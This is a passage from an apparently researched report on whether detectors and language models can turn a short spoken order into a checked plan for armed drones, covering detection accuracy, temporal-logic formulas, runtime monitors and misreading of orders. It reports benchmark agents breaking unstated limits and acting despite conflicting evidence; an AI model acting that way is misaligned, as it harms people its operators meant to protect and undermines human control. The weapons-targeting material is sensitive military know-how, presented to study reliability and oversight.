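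Detectors do far worse on images taken from above. Tsourveloudis tested five on 3,592 drone and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The best, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 27.6%. YOLO-World, which is six times as fast, scored 2.8%. All five had been trained mainly on ground-level pictures, which show cars and buildings from the side.

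Grounding DINO did worst when it was given all 80 category names at once, finding 218 objects and scoring 0.5%. Given only the names of things in each picture, one at a time, it scored 7.4%. Tsourveloudis concludes that the main obstacle is confusion between categories rather than a failure to extract visual features. This seems too strong, because even with the confusion removed the detector missed 96% of the objects. The short lists also came from people who had already labelled the pictures, whereas an officer sending a drone to look behind the ridge would not know in advance what was there.

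Putting "Aerial view of" before each object's name raised the share of correct detections from 60% to 93%, but the detector found about 40% fewer objects. An operator who added those words would see fewer mistakes on the screen but would have no way of noticing the trucks the detector had missed.

Infrared cameras work in the dark but lose colour and most texture, so descriptions like "the red truck" are no longer usable. In *Thermal-Det*, Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026), including a co-author from the US Army's research laboratory, built a detector for infrared images. They converted about a million ordinary pictures into artificial infrared ones and deleted the colour words from the captions. On real infrared images, with no human labels to learn from, the detector achieved an average precision (AP) ranging from 0.065 on one collection to 0.566 on another, where 1 is perfect.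 On the collection they examined most closely, it scored 0.88 for large cars, 0.35 for cars of all sizes and 0.006 for motorcycles.

The detector also tries several learned variants of each category the operator types, along the lines of "hot person" or "silhouette vehicle", and keeps whichever fits best. This improves the results, but an operator who types "vehicle" doesn't choose the variant that produces the match.

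### Tanks, distance and weather

Detectors and related models have improved quickly at recognising military vehicles. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected public photographs of 18 vehicle types, from the T-72 tank to the Fennek scout car. Without special training, the best of the original CLIP models they tried identified 34.8% correctly and a much larger recent relative identified 88.5%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

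That test measured whether models could name a vehicle in a photograph, but a drone has to find the vehicle first. The photos were also fairly clear before the researchers covered parts of them. When 80% of the picture was hidden, one model's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points with solid bars and by 60 with simulated rain. Scattered streaks apparently do more damage than a solid obstacle such as a tree trunk because they leave no part of the vehicle intact.

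Distance causes a similar drop in accuracy. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) used a detector to crop vehicles out of each image and asked larger models to name them. With a list of labels and a prompt to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 73.6% of the time at 1,000 metres and almost as often at 2,000, but only 36.4% of the time at 3,000 to 5,000 metres. In another test, with simulated bad weather, the model labelled a tank a boat, and its output gave the curved hull and surrounding water as reasons. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models would probably do better, but they can't recover detail the camera didn't record.

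The most realistic footage comes from STORE, a European defence project. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles. The footage is private, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. Only YOLO-World accepts descriptions in words. Without further training, it scored an average precision (AP) of 27.1% across the whole set under a lenient overlap rule. The best score was 29.3%, so accepting text put it at little disadvantage. But no detector exceeded 10% under a stricter overlap rule on objects seen from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

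These scores probably understate how useful the detectors are. Some boxes scored lower because they left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to someone who wanted to know whether a tank was there. The project also filmed all the aerial footage in France and all the ground footage in Norway, so the effect of height is hard to separate from the effect of location. Still, a truck often occupies only a few dozen pixels when a drone films it from a distance.

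### "Without", "red" and "behind"

CLIP handles negation badly. Pokhrel and colleagues showed the original CLIP pictures, each with four possible captions. It picked the right caption 69.1% of the time when that caption mentioned only things that were present, but 6.8% of the time when it only said that something was absent. Random guessing would have scored 25%. A caption such as "no toaster" contains the word "toaster", so CLIP tends to match it with pictures that have one.

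Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that models often did no better than chance on a benchmark of 79,000 examples testing negation. Detectors also handle negation poorly. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, report that Grounding DINO had a false-positive rate of 63.2% on descriptions with negation. They partly blame the training captions, since people rarely write down what a photo doesn't show. In one collection of 400 million pictures, only about 0.08% of the caption words were negations.

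If an officer asks for "trucks without a red cross", the phrase may steer the detector towards trucks that have one. Larger models may make this error less often. *NegVQA* (2025), which tested 20 vision-language models on questions with negation, found that performance first fell and then rose as models grew. But a drone is more likely to carry a small or medium-sized model than the largest.

Pokhrel and colleagues get round the problem by searching for the unwanted object directly and then reversing the score. In the simplest form, the score for "no ambulance" is 2c − e, where e is the evidence for an ambulance and c is a reference level between weak and strong evidence. A fuller version, which also compares the competing captions, raised the accuracy of another version of CLIP on the same kind of test from 24.8% to 82.4%.

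On a battlefield, the reversal can fail because it scores a barely visible ambulance as if it were absent. If c is 0.25, an ambulance in plain view with evidence of 0.30 gives "no ambulance" a suitably low score of 0.20, but an ambulance so far away that its evidence is only 0.18 gives it a score of 0.32. This is a problem from the air, where detectors tend to miss small objects.

The evidence is less direct for attributes and spatial relations. Kang and colleagues sorted descriptions by length, and Grounding DINO's average precision fell from 22.6 for descriptions of one to three words to 16.5 for those of ten or more. OWL-ViT, an older detector, fell from 20.7 to 5.3. Longer descriptions usually add colours, states and positions, but length itself may cause some of the drop. Some attributes are also hard to see. In Tsourveloudis's aerial images, working and non-working chimneys are separate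 categories distinguished only by smoke.

Models like CLIP are known to struggle with spatial relations because they can match a caption much like a bag of words, with little regard for order. They can therefore confuse "the truck behind the bus" with "the bus behind the truck", which contains the same words. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, such as "yellow school bus". For longer requests, Carion and colleagues connect it to a language model, which proposes noun phrases, checks what SAM 3 marks, and tries again until the result fits the request. This works considerably better, but it again requires the large model that a small drone has trouble carrying.

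### What the camera can't record

These failures all concern things that are visible in principle, but a description can also name something that has no particular appearance, such as a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tanker that carried diesel to an armoured unit yesterday may be taking heating oil to a hospital today, and it could look identical in pictures from both days.

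The word "enemy" poses the same difficulty, even for vehicles that are obviously military. The STORE project recorded T-72 tanks, a Soviet design, at sites in France and Norway. Correctly detecting a T-72 there would not have shown who was driving it. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so a tank's type doesn't show which side it belongs to in their war either.

The protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they don't keep fighting or try to escape. Soldiers sometimes surrender visibly, by raising their hands or waving a white cloth, and software could learn to look for this. But a crew that has surrendered by radio looks the same as one that hasn't, and a wounded man lying still could look much like one taking aim, especially if he is only 20 pixels long in the image.

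The software gives no error message for a phrase like "enemy fuel truck". It converts the phrase to a vector as easily as it does "fuel truck", and the detector returns a score. The score probably reflects whatever the pictures captioned with "enemy" had in common, perhaps camouflage paint or the look of a certain war. Carion and colleagues recognise that some phrases, such as "brand identity", can't be matched to anything in an image, and their annotators could reject such phrases while preparing the training data. A weapon would need some equivalent check on what the operator types.

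In the STORE tests, Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into one class so that they could include detectors trained on civilian data. They point out that a human would therefore have to judge how threatening each vehicle was.

Human observers who have only the video are in a similar position, and they make mistakes too. But they often have other information. They may know where a convoy set out from or have heard its radio traffic, and they can wait to see where it goes. Software could also use some of that information, but then that information, rather than the match between the picture and the words, would be the reason for identifying the truck as an enemy vehicle.

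### What extra training and a short list recover

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples from the intended use, repairs a good deal of the visual weakness.

| Test | Before | After | Side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 18 military vehicles (van Woerden and colleagues) | 55.6% correct | 88.0% correct | Little gain in simulated snow |
| People and vehicles from the air (Liezenga and colleagues) | AP of 17.5% | AP of 27.1% | From the ground, AP fell from 26.9% to 18.9% |
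| Specialised image collections (Carion and colleagues) | AP of 15.2 | AP of 36.5 | Needs ten examples to learn from |
| Descriptions with negation (Kang and colleagues) | 63.2% false positives | 44.1% false positives | Also changes how the model groups words |

The training greatly improved the model's accuracy on clear pictures but did almost nothing for it in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues measure the share of its clear-weather accuracy that a model keeps, averaged over every amount of snow. That share fell from 54% to 36% after the training, but multiplying it by the clear-weather accuracy gives about 30% correct in snow before and 32% after. They used only 16 training photographs per vehicle and recommend adding obscured ones.

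Fine-tuning may work even better on radar images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned vision-language model identified fine details of targets with 98% accuracy in a public set of military radar images. A human analyst may need months of training to read such images. The benchmark is still in progress, and its images all come from a single source, so the result doesn't show how accurate the model would be with a different radar or landscape.

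Showing the detector an example can also work better than describing the target. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on COCO pictures that contained the object it was asked to find. Its average precision was 76.8 when they drew a box around one such object and asked for others like it, compared with 58.8 when they gave only the name. The example came from the same picture, which made the task easier, and an operator looking for trucks can use this method only once one is in view.

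A closed list of approved phrases deals with a different problem, which is that operators' wording is unpredictable. In their work on distance, Ranasinghe and colleagues found that a detector's confidence on the same image varied with the keywords, which made it hard to choose a threshold. With a fixed list, testers can set a threshold for each phrase and measure its rates of misses and false alarms. They can also leave "enemy" off the list. A list may improve recognition only modestly. At 1,000 metres, GPT-4o named 67.2% of vehicles correctly in its own words and 69.3% when it chose from a list.

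Besides the approved phrases, the list should include phrases that nobody may select as targets, such as "water tanker", "milk tanker" and "fire engine", or the software will label the water tanker a fuel truck again. It also needs an option for "none of these", for which Ranasinghe and colleagues used the label "novel".

An operator whose target isn't on the list has to choose the nearest entry, as with a fixed target class. Adding an entry takes seconds because the text encoder needs no new training. But testing an entry such as "fuel truck" takes about as long as testing a new class, because someone still has to collect pictures of fuel trucks, and of everything that resembles one, from the heights and in the weather in which the drones will fly.

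## How does an order become a plan that software can check?

A list of tested phrases determines what a drone may look for, but the fuel-truck order also contains a deadline, a place to avoid and a result to achieve. Software has to turn the whole order into flight commands. Engineers have four main ways of doing this, which differ in what a person or program can inspect before the drones act.

### From words to movement

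A vision-language-action model, such as the civilian drone tracker described earlier, outputs only moves. A checker can block moves that would break a speed limit or cross a line on the map. But the moves look the same whether the drone is turning towards a fuel truck or a milk tanker, so the checker can't detect that the drone is heading for the wrong one.

A language model can instead call functions from a fixed menu. Krishnan and Ting propose four kinds of command: fly to a point, take off or land, move or spin for a set time, and hover. Each call has a name and a few numbers, so ordinary software can log it and refuse a waypoint inside the village. But a drone can still search the wrong valley by following ten waypoints that are each permitted. Iannoli, in *Autonomous Control of Drone Swarms Using AI Agents*, gave six language models a menu of this kind in a simulator. The models had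 trouble even with fairly simple swarm tasks, but became much more reliable with task-specific planning tools and in-flight safeguards.

The model can also write a program. Engineers can read the code and run it in a simulator before the flight, but reading takes time, and no general procedure can establish what an arbitrary program will do. A behaviour tree, a branching chart of conditions and actions that the vehicle runs through repeatedly, is more restricted. A reviewer can find the branch that ends in a strike and see which conditions must be met first. In both cases the reviewer sees how the drone will act, but still has to work out whether that will achieve what the officer wanted.

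A formal specification is a logical formula that states what must be true during the mission, and software can check a plan against it. A language model translates the order into the formula. A separate planner, which needs no language model, then searches for a route that satisfies it. The officer can inspect the formula before planning starts, and software can also use it to check plans from other sources, such as generated code.

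*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared formulas with generated code on a four-legged robot, using 52 orders, 12 of them impossible to carry out. The planner that worked from formulas aborted the impossible orders. The system that wrote Python code produced acceptable runs for only 23 of the 52 orders and did not recognise the impossible ones. It coped better with unusual phrasing, though, and the paper mentions other orders that the formula system mistranslated, so the 52 orders may have favoured the formula system.

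### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

These formulas use temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The simplest version, linear temporal logic, deals only with the order of events. Signal temporal logic adds clock times and measurements such as distance, and the fuel-truck order needs both. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, use it for drones and define its operators over the time steps of a flight:

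- **Always**, G[a,b] p: the statement p is true at every step from time a to time b.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] p: p is true at one or more steps between a and b.
- **Until**, p U[a,b] q: q is true at some step between a and b, and p is true at every step up to that one.

"Until" is stricter in these formulas than in everyday English. A soldier whose officer says "don't fire until I approve" obeys by never firing if the approval never comes. The formula ¬fire U approved, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until", requires the approval to come, so a planner would count a mission without one as a failure. Liu and colleagues also use a variant called "weak until", which drops this requirement. Someone who picked the wrong one would write a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

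### The fuel-truck order as a formula

Suppose darkness is 90 minutes away and the officer has decided that "clear of the village" means 500 metres. The village clause is the easiest to translate:

G[0,90] (d ≥ 500)

Here d is the distance in metres between the village and the nearest drone, so the clause applies to every drone in the team.

"Find the fuel trucks behind the ridge" becomes

F[0,90] searched

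where "searched" turns true once the drones' cameras have covered the whole area behind the ridge. Any drone may cover any part of it. The formula requires a search because there may be no trucks to find.

"Stop them reaching the bridge before dark" becomes

G[0,90] ¬at_bridge

where "at_bridge" is true whenever one of the fuel trucks is on the bridge. This clause is harder to plan for, because the planner controls the drones and not the trucks. It needs a model of how fast the trucks drive and what the drivers will do when someone attacks them. A plan that satisfies the clause on paper can fail if the drivers do something else.

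The order doesn't state any conditions for a strike, so someone has to add them from the unit's standing rules. For each vehicle x that the drones are tracking, the clause could be

G[0,90] (strike(x) → fuel(x) ∧ ridge(x) ∧ v(x) ≥ 500 ∧ approved(x))

The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". A drone may strike x only if the detector has labelled it a fuel truck, the drones first saw it behind the ridge, it is at least 500 metres from the village, and a person has approved the strike. If ridge(x) instead meant that the truck is behind the ridge now, the drones could not strike it once it had crossed the ridge on its way to the bridge.

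Joining the four clauses with ∧ gives the complete formula. None of its numbers appear in the officer's 20 words.

### How software rejects a plan

Signal temporal logic can give a plan a score as well as a true-or-false result. For the condition d ≥ 500, the score at each step is the margin d − 500. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time span, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of the scores it joins. A plan satisfies the formula if the final score is zero or more.

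Suppose a proposed route takes the nearest drone past the village at 1,400, 900, 420 and 800 metres. The margins over the 500-metre minimum are 900, 400, −80 and 300, and the village clause takes the smallest, −80, as its score. Because the clauses are joined by "and", the plan's score is its lowest clause score. The plan therefore scores −80 or lower however well it does on the other clauses, and the software rejects it. The software can also report that the route comes 80 metres too close at the third point.

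The check tests the drone's position only at sampled moments. Ping and colleagues simulated a drone with a top speed of 5 metres a second and checked its position every second, so it could move at most 5 metres between checks. A drone flying at 20 metres a second with one check a minute would cover 1.2 kilometres between checks, and could cross a small village without failing the test.

A planner uses the formula while it builds the route. Ping and colleagues' system turns the formula into constraints, adds the drone's limits on speed and acceleration, and uses an optimiser to search for a route that satisfies the formula by a large margin. If no route meets all the constraints, the optimiser identifies a small group of them that conflict.

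In one simulation, the operator wanted a drone to avoid an obstacle and reach its goal within 20 seconds. The drone couldn't fly around the obstacle that quickly. A language model chose to relax the deadline instead of the goal's position, and the optimiser calculated a new limit of 30 seconds. The model cannot relax the rules about obstacles and no-fly zones.

Ten extra seconds may not matter for a delivery, but extra time in the fuel-truck order could let the trucks cross the bridge. The software could also relax the village clause unless someone has marked it as a safety rule beforehand. For a weapon, engineers could have the software show the officer the conflict and wait for a decision.

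Wind or an unexpected vehicle can make a flight go wrong even if its plan passed the check. A runtime monitor therefore tests the formula against events as they happen. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying test. It runs on a trace, which lists the statements that are true at each step. If the list for minute 41 contains strike(B) but not approved(B), the trace violates the strike clause.

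A monitor that only reads the log would detect this after the explosion. To prevent the strike, engineers have to place the monitor between the mission software and the weapon, where it can block any strike command unless every condition is true. This doesn't work for the bridge clause, because the event to prevent is a truck's movement, which the monitor can't stop by blocking a command. The monitor also can't report that the search clause has failed until the 90 minutes are over.

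### How often is the translation right?

Early tests produced high scores partly because they used placeholders instead of the names of things. In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) assembled 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in this form, such as "if prop_1, then prop_2". Their best accuracy was 97.5% on sentences that GPT-3 had helped to write and 90.1% on instructions written by volunteers. Liu and colleagues' system, Lang2LTL, also had to match names to places on a map, and it was right 81.8% of the time in 21 cities it hadn't trained on. If a map had two matching places, such as two branches of the same café, the system picked one at random.

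On a benchmark by English and colleagues, NL2TL translated every order correctly when it received placeholders for objects and actions. When the software also had to match phrases to actual objects and actions, the best accuracy was between 46.2% and 60.1%, depending on the setting. In the search-and-rescue setting, its formulas rejected 25% of the traces that the orders allowed and accepted about 21% of those that the orders forbade. A monitor given such a formula would enforce the wrong rule even if the monitor itself worked correctly.

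Later in 2025 the group greatly reduced this problem. In *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a small model chooses each action from a list and then chooses only among objects that fit the action. Its accuracy for search and rescue was 93.4%, compared with 59.0% for Lang2LTL. But the method needs a fixed list of objects and doesn't handle numbers or time limits, so it could not produce the 90 minutes or the 500 metres in the fuel-truck formula. The benchmark's sentences also come from only 43 templates, so their wording is probably more regular than an officer's.

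A small model can learn to translate time limits into formulas. Ping and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on 20,000 pairs of sentences and formulas from Chen and colleagues' collection. On another 4,000 sentences, it reproduced 98.0% of the formulas exactly, including their time limits, up from 45.2% before this training.

The newest comparison is in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026), which counts a translation as correct if it allows exactly the same sequences of events as the intended formula, even if it is written differently.

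| Translator | Robot orders with varied place names | Formula shapes absent from training | Orders to a mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, in the cloud | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the cloud | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small classifier, on board | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra training, on board | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The small classifier has 421 million parameters. For the place-name and mine-rover orders, it answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid somewhere and which place that is, and ordinary software assembles the answers into a formula. This took about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, so a drone with little computing power could translate a new order without a radio link.

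All four did best on the mine rover, where engineers had fixed 36 names and 11 families of orders in advance. When the test combined words such as "always" and "until" in unfamiliar ways, even the best model got about one order in four wrong. As with detectors, accuracy is highest when someone has decided beforehand what operators may ask for.

Schön and colleagues point out that a well-formed formula can still differ from what the user intended. In their question-and-answer design, every set of answers produces a valid formula. If the questions only cover where the robot itself should go, the system can't express "stop them reaching the bridge", but it will still return a formula. The operator gets no error message, and the planner may carry out a task nobody ordered.

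### Translating the formula back

As a safeguard, a person can read the formula before the planner uses it. For *T3 Planner* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the instructions, and people who knew formal methods checked the results. Few units will have such a person at the console. English and colleagues describe a system, ConformalNL2LTL, that refers only doubtful cases to a human, using a statistical threshold that the user sets.

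Software can also turn the formula back into ordinary language, so that someone who can't read logic can check the translation. For the fuel-truck order it might produce, "For the next 90 minutes, every drone stays at least 500 metres from the village." An officer who meant two kilometres would notice the error immediately. Whether such read-backs keep an officer in control during a mission is a separate question.

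*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates the comparison. One language model turns the formula into English, and a model acting as judge compares the result with the original instruction. It scores the logical structure, time operators, time limits and overall meaning from 0 to 100. This should catch a formula that has "eventually" where the order meant "always". But the formulas contain placeholders, so a high score doesn't show that prop_1 refers to the right truck. The comparison also won't reveal a mistake if both models make the same error in interpreting a phrase.

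People aren't reliable at judging what a formula allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people formulas for a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether each would always make the robots win. Their answers were right 45% of the time. Half the formulas guaranteed a win, so answering "yes" every time would have averaged 50%. Participants leaned towards "yes" and usually missed the formulas that allowed the robots to lose. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

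Presenting the formulas as English text made no significant difference. Read-backs may still be useful, because the participants had a harder task than the officer. They had to imagine every game a formula allowed, whereas the officer only has to compare a sentence with an order they have just given. The tendency to approve is still worrying if the officer's approval is the last check. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misunderstandings of temporal logic, warns that a tool will apply a formula even if its user has misunderstood it.

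### A proof about the formula

A check can prove that a plan satisfies a formula within the planner's model of the world. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the order into the formula, and two of Ping and colleagues' examples show what can be lost in that translation.

In an outdoor test, a drone's orders were to search three rescue areas within 60 seconds while avoiding no-fly zones. For each area, the formula only required the drone to be inside at some point during the 60 seconds. The drone found someone waiting for rescue, but it would also have satisfied the formula by clipping the corner of each area with its camera off. In a simulation, the drone had to visit one of two intermediate targets "along the way" to a goal. The formula required it to visit one of the targets and the goal but didn't specify the order, so a plan could have gone to the goal first.

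The fuel-truck formula also has gaps. Its strike clause covers only vehicles that the drones are tracking, so the formula allows bombing the road or the bridge. The bridge clause ends after 90 minutes, so a plan that only delayed the trucks until minute 91 would pass, even if the officer would not accept it.

An engineer can close such gaps, for example by prohibiting any use of a weapon except against an approved vehicle, but someone has to notice them first. The checker can't notice them because it can compare the plan only with the formula.

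The proof also takes the detector's labels as given. If the detector labels a water tanker a fuel truck, the checker treats fuel(x) as true for the tanker. In the earlier example with 200 vehicles, every flagged vehicle would have met this condition, though only about 43% of them were fuel trucks. A person asked to approve each strike might catch some of these mistakes. The formula can guarantee that the software waits for the person's answer, but not that the answer is right.

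The village clause deserves more trust because engineers can measure the usual errors in the map and in the drone's estimate of its own position, then add them to the 500 metres. However, jamming can make the position error much larger.

An order given in words and translated into a formula can therefore be stricter than the settings of some older weapons, such as the Harpy. The fuel-truck formula adds a deadline, a distance from the village and a person's approval. But it defines the kind of target only by fuel(x), which covers anything the detector accepts as a fuel truck.

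## How do language models misread orders?

A planner can check a formula only after someone or something has decided what the officer meant. Most phrases in the fuel-truck order have several sensible readings, and a language model has to pick one. The officer is often partly at fault, but if the model picks a reasonable reading the officer didn't intend, the drones will still do something nobody wanted.

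### Five ways to misread twenty words

A reference error links a phrase to the wrong thing. The map may show two ridges, and "behind" depends on the viewpoint. The officer probably means the far side as seen from the command post, but a drone that has already crossed the ridge has the near side behind it. "Them" is just as ambiguous. The strike clause in the fuel-truck formula covers a truck that drives off after the drones have seen it behind the ridge, but not one that left before they arrived or one that joined the convoy later. The officer surely wants those trucks stopped too.

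A model makes a scope error when it attaches a phrase to the wrong part of an order. In "Find the trucks and stop them reaching the bridge before dark", the phrase "before dark" may apply to "reaching", in which case the trucks may cross at midnight. It may instead set a deadline for the strike, and it could also limit the search. Suppose the drones find the trucks ten minutes before dark, half an hour's drive from the bridge. Under the first reading the drones need not act, because the trucks cannot reach the bridge before dark, but under the second they must attack at once.

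Some terms in orders are vague. "Dark" could mean sunset or the end of nautical twilight, when the sun is 12 degrees below the horizon. In much of Europe, these are an hour or more apart. The right distance for "clear of the village" depends on the warhead, the wind, and whether a burning tanker could roll downhill.

Other errors come from unstated limits. The officer may not have said to leave the bridge intact, for example, because everyone in the unit knows that the brigade has to cross it tomorrow.

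Finally, circumstances can change after the order is given. If the trucks turn back, the system could treat the task as finished, keep watching until dark, or destroy them while it has the chance. If they turn into the village, the order's two sentences conflict. The officer would decide based on the order's purpose, perhaps to keep fuel from tanks across the river, but that purpose isn't in the 20 words.

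### When the software mishears

A spoken order may reach the model with the wrong words. "Ridge" and "bridge" differ by one consonant, and mistaking "ridge" for "bridge" would send the drones to search behind the bridge.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems on English recordings with a fan running. Google's Gemini got 1.6% of words wrong, and a system from Deepgram got 7.0% wrong. If errors were independent, a 20-word order would contain at least one wrong word about 28% of the time with Gemini and 77% with Deepgram. In practice, errors tend to cluster, and many are harmless.

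*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tested drone commands in artificial speech generated from 14 voice samples with 11 accents. Speech-recognition software transcribed the speech, and a small language model chose one of 13 actions and one of nine drones or groups of drones. The model got both right 50.6% of the time in clean audio and 42.5% in noise. Many errors came from words that sound alike, such as "drone too" or "team read", and "Drone four, zoom" once became "Drone person". When the model was told to allow for such mix-ups, its accuracy rose to 70.5% in clean audio and 62.9% in noise.

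Trained operators with good microphones would probably do better. Some of the artificial speech was hard even for people to understand, and the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of about 15% of commands.

In their system, the model also sometimes confused "abort", which ends the mission and makes a drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover. Better speech recognition wouldn't fix this problem, and "stop what you are doing" could mean either. As a safeguard, the design asks the operator to confirm critical commands such as "abort", even when the model's confidence is high. That makes sense for a survey drone, but on an armed one it would delay an operator trying to call off a strike.

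Language models can also misread military abbreviations and jargon. According to *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), a NATO research team stressed that models need accurate knowledge of both. An officer might call the fuel trucks "POL trucks", for petroleum, oil and lubricants. "EOD" means end of day in an office but usually explosive ordnance disposal in an army. Even plain words can have special meanings. To an artillery crew, "repeat" is an order to fire again, so soldiers who miss a radio message ask the sender to "say again". A large model's training data probably covered these terms, but a small model on a drone may not have learned them. Units also have their own abbreviations.

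### What soldiers have besides the words

Armies have long experience of unclear orders, and they give subordinates much more than 20 words when there is time. NATO armies commonly use a five-paragraph format that covers the situation, the mission, how to carry it out, supplies, and command and communications. A soldier who has received the full order should know where friendly troops are and which ridge the officer means. US doctrine also defines the verbs, so "block", "delay" and "destroy" are different tasks, whereas "stop" could mean any of them.

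The format also includes the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes the Australian definition, a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state", which guides subordinates when they have no further orders. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) explains that a brigade's planners also consider the intent of the division and corps above them, and work out tasks that nobody stated but the mission requires. A planner who knows that the division will need the bridge can infer that it must remain standing.

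Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may use force, and they apply even if the officer giving an order doesn't mention them. For example, they might require a higher commander to approve any attack on a bridge.

Read-back, in which the listener repeats an order to the speaker, guards against mishearing. In close air support, a pilot repeats the target's elevation and location and any restrictions to the controller on the ground. This would expose a confusion of "ridge" and "bridge", but a soldier can repeat "stay clear of the village" perfectly and still have the wrong distance in mind. The person hearing the read-back may also fail to challenge a mistake, which *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) lists among the known errors in air traffic control.

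Much of this could go into a model's prompt, including the full order, the rules of engagement and the intent of two higher commanders. Shared training is harder to supply. After months of exercises, a sergeant knows what a particular officer means by "clear of" because the officer has corrected the sergeant's mistakes. Developers could record such corrections and train a model on them. But a later software update might change how the model reads the same phrase, and the officer might not find out until the next mission.

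### Asking or guessing

A soldier who isn't sure which ridge the officer means can ask. Researchers have tested whether AI agents do the same, mostly on office and software tasks.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions, one complete and six with something vague or missing. The models ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. The study checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the limits its user had in mind.

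| What the request lacked | A similar gap in the fuel-truck order | Finished | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | No mention of stopping the trucks | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Key context | No mention of the ridge | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits | No distance from the village | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any statement of the limits | No warning to spare the bridge | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

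In the last row, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke a limit in every task they finished. The design makes this result look worse than it is, because the tasks offered shortcuts that the agents had no way of knowing were forbidden. A person might have taken some of them too. Still, an officer who checked only whether the trucks had stopped would not find out whether the system had destroyed the bridge.

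The agents seldom asked questions, and an agent that doesn't suspect a limit exists has little reason to ask about it. In the incomplete versions, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to these questions would have raised the last figure in the table only from zero to 3.2%.

Newer models ask somewhat more questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases where users wanted information. Across all the models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. When the task was to change something, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first,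 but in only 16% where the user told them to go ahead, as an officer in a hurry probably would.

Some agents notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models did worst when conflicting evidence turned up during the work, averaging 28%. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

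In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to handle a problem that emerged during a task, it had received the relevant information and went ahead anyway. A drone that failed this way could read a report that the trucks had turned back and still attack them. The models were also no more likely to hold back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report.

Developers can train agents to ask for clarification when an instruction is vague. In one test, an agent called *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly chose whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions, vague and clear. But asking requires a connection to its operator, which a drone behind a ridge may not have.

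### The same order in other words

Models that turn words directly into movement can be much more sensitive to wording than soldiers, who would hardly notice whether an officer said "fuel trucks" or "fuel lorries".

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 on simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 attempts per phrase. It succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" 6% of the time. They searched for large differences, so these are extreme cases, but smaller ones were common. Success rates differed by at least 18 percentage points in 44% of pairs of phrases for tasks in the model's final round of training, and in 5% of pairs for other tasks.

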